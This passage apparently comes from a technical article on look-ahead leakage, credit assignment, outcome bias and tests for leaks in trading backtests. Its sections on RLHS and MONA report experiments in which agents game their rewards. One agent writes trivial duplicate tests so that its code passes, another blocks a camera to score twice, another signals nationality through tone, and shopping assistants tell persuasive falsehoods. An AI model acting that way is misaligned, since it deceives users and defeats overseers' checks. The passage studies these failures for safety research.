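Another approach changes the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward for actions that the student cannot match with its limited view. *RAIL* (2026) also trains teachers to suit students that see less than they do. When the teacher is fixed, Weihs and colleagues have the student imitate it only where the student can predict the teacher's action, and learn from rewards everywhere else. In the door example, the student would then stop guessing and could discover the lock.

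### Subtracting luck from the return

Reinforcement learning can use later information in a different way, to work out how much of a result was due to the action. Policy-gradient methods multiply the return G, the total reward after an action, by the direction that makes the action more likely. Much of the return may be luck. To reduce this noise, developers subtract a number called a baseline, b, so that each training step is

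(G − b) ∇log π(a | h).

A baseline that depends only on h, which the agent saw before acting, doesn't change the average step. The action probabilities sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero and the subtracted amounts cancel on average. The usual choice is V(h), the average return from h.

Suppose an agent chooses action A, worth 1, and action B, worth 0, equally often. Luck then adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability, whichever action the agent chose. A single number θ sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so ∇log π is 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. The table gives the resulting step for three baselines. A positive step makes A more likely.

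| Action and luck | Return | Subtract the average return, 0.5 | Subtract the return itself | Subtract 0.5 and the luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +10 | 11 | 5.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, −10 | −9 | −4.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, +10 | 10 | −4.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, −10 | −10 | 5.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average step | | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the step | | 25 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, the average step is right, but individual steps are about twenty times too large and often point the wrong way. The agent needs around 400 attempts just to bring the standard error of the average down to 0.25, the size of the correct step. Subtracting the return removes the noise, but the agent then learns nothing. If we subtract only the luck, every attempt gives the correct step, although nobody could have known the luck when the agent acted.

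The reward for Trading-R0 applied the same idea by subtracting the market's later return from the share's. This is sound as long as the agent's own trades are too small to move the market.

### When the baseline reveals the action

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition that separates the luck from the return. Let Φ be some later information, and let V(h, Φ) be the average return given both h and Φ. The baseline V(h, Φ) leaves the average step unchanged if the action is independent of Φ given h:

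P(a | h, Φ) = π(a | h).

In words, learning Φ must not help someone who already knows what the agent saw to guess its action. If this holds, the subtracted amounts cancel for each value of Φ, as they do for an ordinary baseline. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that G − V(h, Φ) varies no more than G − V(h).

They give the example of a girl who plays football badly but whose team wins because a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce her mistakes. A baseline that includes the teammate's skill corrects for this. It can include that skill because her play did not affect it, but it cannot include the final score, which partly depends on how she played.

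If Φ reveals the action completely, subtracting the baseline removes the action's whole effect and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because training attributes every outcome to chance. A partial leak weakens learning. If the last baseline in the table also used a later signal that identified the agent's action correctly 80 per cent of the time, the average step would shrink from 0.25 to 0.16.

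The method learns Φ from the record of each attempt. A second network tries to guess the action from h and Φ, and training penalises any Φ that makes guessing easier. This doesn't perfectly separate luck from the agent's own influence. On a simple task with almost no luck, the method did worse than usual because it still attributed some of the agent's influence to chance.

When Φ does depend on the action, a correction can restore the right average. The quantity that multiplies ∇log π becomes

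G − [π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ)] V(h, Φ).

The ratio gives less weight to the baseline when Φ points to the action that the agent took, and more when it points to another. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, had already used the return itself as the later information. V(h, Φ) is then simply G, so the action's credit is

[1 − π(a | h) / P(a | h, G)] G.

For example, suppose action A wins a game 80 per cent of the time and action B 40 per cent, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the agent chooses each action equally often. Two thirds of wins follow A, so a win after A earns 1 − 0.5/(2/3) = 0.25. The other third follow B, so a win after B earns 1 − 0.5/(1/3) = −0.5. Both results make A more likely, and the average step is 0.1, the same as without a baseline. Subtracting the return without the ratio would give 0.

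The correction works only if the later information never rules out an action that the policy might have taken. The example with luck of ±10 breaks this rule, since a return of 11 can only follow A. Applying the formula there gives an average step of 0.125, half the correct size. The ratio can also add noise. In addition, a program has to estimate P(a | h, Φ) from experience.

Mesnard and colleagues compared the methods in a game where an agent can pick up a key in one room, collect apples in the next and then use the key to open a door for a reward of 1. When each apple was worth 1, their method did as well as ordinary training, but two versions of Harutyunyan and colleagues' method did poorly. When the apples' value was randomly set to 1 or 10 in each game, ordinary training needed about 3 billion steps before the agent opened the door 80 per cent of the time. With a baseline that accounted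 for the apples' value, the agent learned to fetch the key far sooner.

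## Judging an action by what was known or by how it turned out

A baseline removes luck from a reward by calculation. Many rewards come instead from a grader, either a person or another model, that rates what the agent did. The developer then has to decide whether to show the grader how the action turned out.

An agent can take or decline a bet that wins 60 per cent of the time. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1, so taking the bet earns 0.2 on average and declining it earns 0. The agent takes the bet and loses.

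If the developer uses the result as the agent's reward, a good decision that turns out badly gets a reward of −1. This reward is noisy but right on average, like the later share prices used to train trading agents.

Rewarding an agent with a grader's rating differs from rewarding it with the money won or lost, because the ratings of a grader who knows the result may not be proportional to the money. Suppose a profitable bet wins 60% of the time, and the grader gives 5 points after a win and −10 after a loss. Taking the bet then averages −1 point, so training teaches the agent to decline it. Ratings of 5 and −5 would average +1, which has the right sign, but the average would still be +1 if losses were large enough to make the bet lose money.

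Letting the agent see the result before it bets is leakage. The agent would then bet only when it was going to win, and would earn 0.6 per opportunity, three times what the bet is worth in real use.

### Graders who know the result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a physician recommends heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. The students knew the risk in both versions of the case, but on a scale from −3 to 3 they rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

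Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said it should not. Those seven still rated successful decisions higher on average. Four students believed they had ignored the outcomes, and all four showed the bias. An instruction to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent this bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

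Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments used simple bets. In one, a man turned down a certain 200 dollars for an 80 per cent chance of 300. The students knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the outcome and that the man had no further information. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

If a developer used these ratings as rewards, the gamble would earn an average reward of 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 4.7. The students rated taking the certain 200 dollars at 9.3 when they learned that the gamble would have won and 15.1 when it would have lost, an average of about 10.5. Training would therefore favour the certain money, although the gamble pays 40 dollars more on average. An ordinary dislike of risk could explain that preference, but not the 14-point gap between the ratings for winning and losing the same gamble.

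Language models can show a related bias when they act as judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the final answer is right. For example, a judge might accept the argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits.

A grader can still have good reason to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that it may be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. For example, someone who doesn't know the odds of a bet can reasonably take a loss as a sign that the odds were poor. Baron and Hershey's experiments remove this reason by giving the students all the relevant information that the decision-maker had.

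### Feedback after a simulated result

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They usually judge a response before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards persuasive falsehoods, because the rating depends on how well the user expects things to go, and a lie can raise that expectation. In the paper's alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the grader sees a simulated result before giving feedback.

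In the main test, an AI shopping assistant serves a customer who wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. The assistant can read a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the customer, decides what to buy and then compares the service of two assistants. With immediate feedback, it makes the comparison right after the conversation. With hindsight, it is first told how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television really has 8K resolution.

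Liang and colleagues score the benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.67.

An assistant based on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. When the assistant was trained with simulated hindsight instead, its rating fell to 0.41 but the benefit rose to 0.18.

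The theory behind this compares two estimates of the customer's benefit. Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s a possible state of the world, and U(s, z) the benefit if the customer acts on z in that world. Then

immediate value = Σₛ b(s | z) U(s, z)
hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) U(s, z).

Here b is what the customer now believes, and w is the estimate of a world model, a program that simulates results without using the conversation as input. A false claim about 8K resolution changes b, which raises the immediate value, but it can't change w. If the claim persuades the customer to buy the wrong television, the assistant's score now goes down.

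Liang and colleagues conclude that the world model doesn't have to be accurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant says. When they used the assistant's own small model to simulate results, the benefit was still 0.12. But such errors can still train the assistant to give bad advice. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks, training will favour recommending that brand.

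They also prove that a grader who sees enough of what follows an action will judge it almost like one who sees everything that follows. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then seeing only the next N steps changes a comparison by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 if the grader sees no later steps and about 0.05 if the grader sees 50. They assume that the grader's choices follow the total reward apart from random error, so the proof does not cover outcome bias.

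Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with assistants based on Llama-3-8B.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers could not tell which assistant was better until they knew what they had bought. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, at least in a shop where customers have no other way to check the assistant's claims.

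Luck plays little part in this shop, however, because the television's resolution was usually in the table that the assistant had read. An unsuitable purchase is therefore mostly evidence of bad advice, and the grader can use the outcome to infer what the adviser knew, which Baron and Hershey consider legitimate. Honest advice to take the 60 per cent bet would be harder to grade, because the bet loses in 40 per cent of accurate simulations. A grader who saw one of those losses might mark the advice down. Showing the grader many simulated results would help. There appears to be no published independent test of the method.

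### Approval before the result

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping an action's results out of the feedback on it. They are concerned with agents that act over many steps, where an early action can corrupt the scoring of later ones. An overseer who sees only the resulting high score may reward a plan that nobody would have approved.

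Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action at step t that maximises

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

the sum of all rewards from then on. MONA maximises only

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer may think far ahead, but must not base the estimate on what the action actually brings about. Later rewards therefore never reinforce an earlier step.

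In one experiment, a language model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes the code. Another model scores whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The code earns its reward by passing those tests. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and that the code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.8 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests by 1.1 to 0.9. MONA leaves the code's later reward out of the tests' score, so both kinds of test earn 0.1 and training doesn't favour the easy ones.

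After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When a problem asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, thorough tests. Each step was rewarded in the same way for both agents, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting later rewards reinforce earlier actions. The set-up is somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

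A simpler experiment uses a grid on which an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward for both.

In MONA, the approval is the score that a well-behaved agent could expect from the next position. Suppose the agent is six steps from finishing properly. A step towards the hole has a reward of −0.01 and leads to a position worth 0.95, for a total of 0.94. A step towards blocking the camera has the same reward but leaves the agent seven steps from finishing, a position worth 0.93, for a total of 0.92. Neither total includes the reward for the second box.

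*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. But its approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, and a real overseer could seldom provide such approval.

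Heath also tried approval from two simple classifiers, one trained to recognise intended behaviour and one to recognise cheating. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to cheat at it, and because training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The classifiers also need examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise cheating.

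### What foresight costs

An overseer who knows that the bet wins 60 per cent of the time will approve of it whether it wins or loses, so the agent gets a reward without noise. But if the overseer wrongly thinks that the bet wins 45 per cent of the time, they will disapprove every time, and under MONA the agent can't learn from its wins that the overseer is mistaken.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought its move 37 in the second game was a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because the overseer would not have approved of it. In Go, missing such moves would bring no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly.

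How well an agent trained with MONA performs depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well the best play would do from each position. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They propose MONA for agents whose plans people may be unable to judge. They did not recommend it for the less capable systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

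### When the result itself misleads

MONA does not stop an agent from cheating within a single step. A shopping assistant can tell a pleasing lie in one response, and an overseer who believes it will approve. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and would address it by helping overseers judge single steps better. They object to showing overseers simulated results, which is the approach Liang and colleagues take, because it can bring back cheating over several steps.

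The researchers tested this with loan applications. An agent summarises an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The researchers biased the answer key so that it accepted every Welsh applicant and rejected every English one. The key matched the decision warranted by the applicant's finances in only 70 per cent of cases. A decision earns 1 if it matches the key and −1 if it does not, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

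The ordinary agent scored more than that, while the MONA agent scored about 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed model make a decision from each summary and used that decision's score as MONA's approval instead. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants. Limiting the agent to one step at a time no longer helped, because the approval now depended on the result.

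The loan experiment fails because its answer key rewards discrimination, while the shopping experiment works because its outcome measures what the customer wanted. Simulated hindsight therefore suits tasks in which promises are hard to check but results are easy to check. Judging by foresight is safer when the agent can influence how others score the result, provided that the overseer understands each step. A coding agent that writes its own tests and tells its user how well the work went could mislead a grader through both the tests and the report, and neither set of experiments covers that combination.

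## Tests that reveal look-ahead leakage

A developer can often detect look-ahead leakage without knowing where in the code it is. The two-histories test requires two histories that are the same up to the decision. A recorded market provides only one, so the developer makes the other by deleting or changing everything after the decision.

### Cutting off the data

The simplest test runs the backtest on all the data, then reruns each decision using only the data up to that point. If a decision changes, it must have depended on later data.

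A centred three-day average combines a day's closing price with the closes of the day before and the day after. For example, a share closes at 100 on Monday, 102 on Tuesday, 99 on Wednesday and 105 on Thursday, and a rule buys at the close whenever the average is at least 2 above the price. With all the data, Wednesday's average is (102 + 99 + 105)/3 = 102, so the rule buys at 99, just before the price rises to 105. When the developer deletes everything after Wednesday, the program averages the two remaining prices and gets 100.5, which is only 1.5 above the price. The rule no longer buys, and this change reveals the leak. An ordinary average of the last three closes is 100.33 in both runs.

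If the rule required the average to be only 1 above the price, it would buy in both runs, and comparing only the decisions would miss the leak. The average would still change from 102 to 100.5, so the developer should also compare the numbers used in each decision.

*Lookahead analysis*, from the manual of the open-source trading program Freqtrade, describes a command that automates this test. Freqtrade calculates every indicator for the whole period before the simulated trading begins, which makes it easy to write a strategy that leaks. The command first runs a full backtest. For each trade, it then runs two more, one on data that end just after the entry and one on data that end just after the exit. It counts a biased entry if the purchase does not reappear at the same time in the first shortened backtest, and a biased exit if the sale does not reappear in the second. The separate counts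 are useful because an exit can leak even when the entry does not. The command also compares the indicators across the backtests at the entry and exit times.

Two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to future data, such as the simulated trader running out of money in one of them. The command therefore sets a practically unlimited balance and a fixed trade size. Freqtrade's source code also skips trades that ended only because the backtest forced them to close.

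The command checks only the trades that took place. Suppose a strategy has an exit for crashes that uses later prices. If the test period contains no crash, the exit never fires, and the command reports no bias. The developer has to choose a period in which every signal fires at least once.

Leaks that prevent trades are also hard to find this way. If a rule skips a purchase whenever the price is about to fall, the backtest contains only good purchases, and all of them may reappear when the rule is rerun without the later data. A thorough test also compares the decisions not to trade in the two runs.

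Freqtrade's shortened data end one bar after the entry or exit, because the program can't open a trade on the last bar and always closes open trades there. A rule that looks only one bar ahead, such as the centred average, may therefore go undetected.

Deleting later rows also does not undo later corrections to earlier rows. If a company restated its March profit in June, a table downloaded today has the restated figure in the March row, and both runs will use it. Finding this leak requires point-in-time data, which keep the figure as it stood on each past date.

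### Changing the future

A developer can replace later data with random values, instead of deleting them, and see whether earlier decisions change. The table stays complete, so the program does not have to handle missing values at the end. The developer can also alter one source at a time, such as prices or news, to trace a leak.

Language models complicate the comparison because they may give different answers to the same prompt. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, avoids this by comparing the model's inputs instead of its decisions. The agents in the study trade 56 US shares and decide after every fifth market close. The harness records the model's replies, then replays them, without calling the model again, on three copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen cutoff is random. The model's input up to the cutoff must be byte-for-byte identical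 in every copy.

Whether the test detects a leak depends on where the cuts fall. A common mistake is to match headlines to prices by calendar date, so that a headline published at 16:05 on Monday appears in the prompt for Monday's 16:00 close. If the cut is at Monday's close, the test replaces the headline, and the change in Monday's prompt reveals the leak. If the cut is on Wednesday, the test misses the leak because the headline comes before the cut and Monday's prompt stays the same. A simple headline rule gained 0.32 per cent per trade with this mistake and fills at the close, but lost 0.07 per cent with correct times and fills at the next open.

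Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when the cuts were at fixed fractions of the period, but caught all 48 leaks when the cuts were on the days the agent made decisions.

The change to the data must also be large enough to alter a leaky rule's decision. If the rule sells whenever tomorrow's low is below 90, changing that low from 95 to 97 will not affect the decision. Testing several random versions of the future, some with much higher prices and some with much lower ones, reduces the chance of missing a leak. Rare leaks require many checks. If a leak affects one decision in 100 and the developer tests 50 decisions at random, the chance of missing it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

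A replay can't reveal what the model memorized in training, because the recorded replies already reflect that memorization. Wang tests for memorization separately by asking the model about past price moves without showing it any data.

### Running the system on random prices

Both tests miss some errors. If a price drops straight from 99 to 92, skipping a stop at 97, a faulty backtest will record a sale at 97 whether or not the later data are there. Running the backtest on random prices can expose such errors. By the optional stopping theorem, no exit rule can make money on average without using future prices when the price has no tendency to rise or fall, so a reliable profit means that something in the backtest is wrong.

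In the coin example, selling just before the first fall earns 0.875 on average. Over 100 random paths, the standard error of that average is about 0.11, so the average will usually be about eight standard errors above zero. Without the leak, selling just after the first fall will usually average between −0.26 and 0.26. A leak worth only 0.02 per trade would take tens of thousands of paths to detect, but simulating them takes very little computation.

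The right simulation depends on the error being tested for. To test stops and targets, the developer should generate prices in small steps and then summarise them into bars, so that they know the true order of events. A developer who shuffles a real share's past returns has to subtract the average return first, because a share that rose on average will still rise after shuffling.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) applies this test to the whole process of building a strategy, including data preparation, tuning and model selection. The simulated markets have realistic features such as calm and turbulent periods, but past data cannot be used to predict the average of future returns. A process fails if the strategy it selects makes a statistically significant profit on simulated data from after the selection.

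Testing a strategy on data later than the data used to choose it is essential, because any search finds something that worked in the past. A t-statistic is an average return divided by its standard error, and researchers often treat a value above 2 as significant. The best of 100 independent, worthless strategies typically has a t-statistic of about 2.7 on the data used to choose it.

In some of Nikolopoulos's simulated markets, the true value of an asset is unpredictable, but recorded prices bounce between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. A strategy that profits in these markets exploits the same kind of pricing error that inflated the returns on corporate bonds.

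A process without a leak can still fail a test on random prices by chance. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least once when tested on 20 independent markets. Nikolopoulos also notes that standard tests give significant results too often in samples as short as a year. A leak will usually cause failures in market after market, so repeating the test distinguishes a leak from a chance failure.

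A pass is also limited evidence that an agent is free of leakage, because the test detects only leaks that exist in the simulated market. A language model can't have memorized simulated prices, so it will pass even if it has memorized every real one. The test will detect a leak through news only if the simulated headlines are related to the simulated prices.

### Checking a pipeline without running it

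All three tests run a system on particular data at particular moments, so they may miss leaks that appear under other conditions. Fonseca proposes examining the pipeline instead, which is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a decision.

The idea comes from computer security, where a program has non-interference if its secret inputs can't affect its public outputs. Two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must then produce the same public outputs. Fonseca calls look-ahead freedom temporal non-interference because the secret inputs are the data from after the decision, and the public output is the decision.

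Fonseca distinguishes the reference time of data, which is the moment they describe, from their availability time, which is the moment somebody could first read them. If a company's accounts for the quarter ending 31 March come out on 20 April, the profit figure has a reference time of 31 March and an availability time of 20 April. Sorting a table by reference time can easily create a leak.

The check works out the latest availability time of anything that could influence each result:

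- Raw data keep their recorded availability time.
- A calculation is available only when the last of its inputs is.
- Putting a new date on a value does not make it available any earlier.
- A request to a point-in-time database "as of" some date is available on that date, because the database returns only what existed by then.
- A decision at time t passes only if everything that could influence it was available by t.

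Suppose a trader divides the share price on 10 April by the profit for the quarter ending in March. The ratio is available on 20 April, so a decision on 12 April that uses it fails the check. It still fails if a programmer labels the ratio "31 March". If the program instead queries the database for the latest profit figure available on 12 April, it gets the previous quarter's, and the decision passes.

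### Why no program can certify every pipeline

Fonseca also proves that no program can correctly tell, for every possible pipeline, whether it is free of look-ahead. The proof uses the halting problem. For any computer program, one can build a pipeline that runs it one step a day and uses tomorrow's price in its decisions only once the program halts. Checking this pipeline for look-ahead would therefore reveal whether the program ever halts, which no program can determine in every case.

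This pipeline leaks if and only if the program halts. A perfect leak detector could therefore determine whether any given program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Running more tests can reveal a leak but can't prove that there is none. A program can search for a leak by trying every day and every change to the data after that day until a decision changes. This search will eventually find a leak if one exists, but otherwise it never ends.

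Fonseca's check applies only to pipelines in which the values in the data never determine when other data become available. Availability can depend only on recorded times, fixed delays, and the earliest or latest of several times. Most ordinary steps meet this condition, including averages over past days, joined tables and searches of a dated archive. The check goes through the steps once, so its running time grows linearly with the length of the pipeline, as long as the rules for availability stay simple. Fonseca confirmed this linear growth on pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps.

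The halting problem can still arise under this restriction, because the pipeline above could put its condition in an ordinary calculation instead of in an availability time. The check avoids this problem by rejecting any pipeline in which a later value could reach the decision, without examining whether the calculation uses that value. It therefore accepts only leak-free pipelines, but it may reject some leak-free pipelines too.

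### What the checker caught

Fonseca compared the checker with two tests that run the pipeline, a two-run test and a tiling test. The two-run test changes later data at a sample of moments. *Causify DataFlow* (2025), a paper on software for processing data streams, uses tiling tests, which split the data into blocks in several ways and check that the output stays the same. If a calculation uses tomorrow's row, its output should change when a block ends today.

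Fonseca built 33 pipelines with leaks and 20 without.

| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | False alarms, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca's checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed the pipelines to defeat the tests, so these figures do not show how often each method would miss a leak in practice. Some leaks occurred only between the sampled moments, others depended on a threshold that the test's changes did not cross, and others gave a later value an earlier date. The tiling test was also Fonseca's own version, so its failure to catch any of the 33 leaks is weak evidence against the tests in DataFlow.

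The 15 false alarms were also deliberate. In each, a later value entered a calculation but had no effect on the result, for example because the calculation subtracted it from itself. The checker can't detect that the value cancels out. Real pipelines seldom contain such calculations, so the rate of false alarms in ordinary use is probably much lower than 75 per cent.

On real market data, a separate two-run test found no leak in any of the four pipelines that the checker accepted. The checker rejected all five leaky versions, including one that the two-run test missed. That version used weekly figures before their release, but the early figures happened not to change the result at the sampled moments.

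The guarantee covers only pipelines written in Fonseca's small formal language, so a developer must first translate an ordinary Python backtest into it correctly. It also relies on correct availability times. If a database records that the accounts came out on 1 April when they actually came out on 20 April, the checker will accept a pipeline that uses them between those dates, which is a leak.

The checker also cannot detect leakage through a language model's weights. It assumes that a calculation uses only the inputs it receives, but a model that has memorized facts about the 2022 market adds information that no input contains. Fonseca suggests extending the method to treat the model's training cutoff as an availability time. A model with a 2024 cutoff would then fail the check for any decision in 2022, even if it had memorized nothing useful. This would still require knowing the true cutoff,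 and the dates that developers publish are only a rough guide.

### Why corrections for luck do not help

Researchers who try many strategies and report the best one can correct for the luck involved. A common method is the Deflated Sharpe Ratio, which estimates how confident one can be that a strategy beats the best result expected from luck alone. If N strategies have no real advantage and their Sharpe ratios have variance V, the best of them will have a ratio of about

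S₀ = √V [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The method then compares the reported ratio S with S₀ over T periods:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4)].

The denominator adjusts for returns that are lopsided (γ₃) or have many extreme values (γ₄). Researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

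In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) gave a strategy the next day's return as an input and then applied these corrections. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 for 2017 to 2021 and 51.5 for the held-out years 2022 to 2025. It passed the Deflated Sharpe Ratio test with the highest possible score, 1.00.

If the annual Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried have a standard deviation of 1, the formula puts the bar S₀ at about 2.5 after 100 tries and 4.9 after a million. No realistic number of tries would raise it to 34.7. The correction only tests whether luck could explain the result, so it doesn't detect a result produced by a leak. Held-out data do not help because they contain the leak too.

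The leaky strategy also passed a test for overfitting. The test divides the data into 16 blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them and checks its rank on the other half, then repeats this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. A strategy that uses tomorrow's return will rank first in both halves every time.

The corrections cannot detect leakage, but Gencay's other experiments show that they can identify a strategy that did well by luck. A language model searched for strategies without access to later prices, and the best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, better than holding the shares. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 0.86, below the required level, and its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 on the held-out years.

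Gencay chose an extreme case on purpose, and a Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any experienced reader suspicious. A smaller leak can also pass, for the same reason, while producing a believable result.

### Language models as auditors

A language model can read ordinary code, which Fonseca's checker can't, and look for leaks that no test has triggered. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works with 48 pairs of backtests. Both backtests in a pair used the same strategy, but one had a planted flaw. The eight kinds of flaw included look-ahead, unrealistic fills and testing only on companies that survived.

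The clean versions matter because an auditor that flags everything will find every flaw. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which audited each backtest both as code and as a written description.

| Prompt | Flaws found in code | Clean code flagged | Flaws found in descriptions | Clean descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list of flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 39 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
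| List of the eight flaws | 48 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| List, and a warning that clean backtests are common | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

Without a list, the model flagged more clean programs than flawed ones. If 10 of every 100 backtests had a flaw, only about 8 per cent of those it flagged would be flawed. It often flagged steps taken to prevent leakage, such as leaving a gap between training and test data.

The model found all six look-ahead flaws even without the list, but it found only one of the six programs that prepared their inputs with statistics from the whole data set, and none of the six matching descriptions. Using those statistics is also look-ahead leakage, but it happens in a routine preparation step and is easier to overlook.

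The warning removed the false alarms for DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, although Gemini missed six flaws. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini both found every flaw, but GPT-4.1 mini still flagged 8 of the 48 clean programs and GPT-4o mini flagged 38. Asking DeepSeek to act as a sceptical reviewer brought back five false alarms, and asking it to act as a risk manager brought back six. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide, since 35 per cent of the judgments on clean backtests were wrong even among the audits with the highest confidence.

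The perfect scores warrant some caution. The warning was accurate because half of the backtests were clean, but it might make a model too trusting where most backtests are flawed. Zero false alarms on 48 clean programs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7 per cent. Ulesov and colleagues also wrote the backtests themselves, and real code may be harder to audit. They tested only small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better.

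*FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites these false alarms and uses ordinary programs to check dates and recalculate results. Agents were asked to find their own data and build a backtest for a simulated investor. A language model judged other parts of the work. Its critical checks alone would have accepted 11 per cent of 150 sessions, but each of those sessions failed at least one of the programs' checks.

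Most of those failures were probably not look-ahead. In 15 sessions, the agent delivered the right strategy and used no data from after the cutoff. Fourteen of those backtests were free of look-ahead, but none included trades that reproduced its reported returns. The judge agreed closely with human experts on the material it read, but that was only the conversation and the report, which did not show these errors.

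A language model is more useful for suggesting where a leak might be than for deciding whether there is one. If it flags a line of code, the developer can change the later data that the line reads and rerun the decision to see whether it changes. If the model was wrong, the test has added only one extra run.

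## Harnesses built so that later information cannot enter

Tests can find a leak only after it exists. A developer can also build the harness to withhold later data from the agent and to limit what the agent can do with the data it receives. Both measures require knowing when each piece of data became available.

### Data with two dates

The financial company B. Riley ended its first quarter of 2025 on 31 March. In May, it told shareholders that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report, and estimated a profit of $1 million to $6 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *B. Riley Files Long-Overdue Report With Loss Instead of Profit* (2025), the report that it finally filed on 18 November showed a loss of $12 million. A point-in-time database keeps both figures:

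| Period described | Available from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter to 31 March 2025 | May 2025 | Profit of $1 million to $6 million (estimate) |
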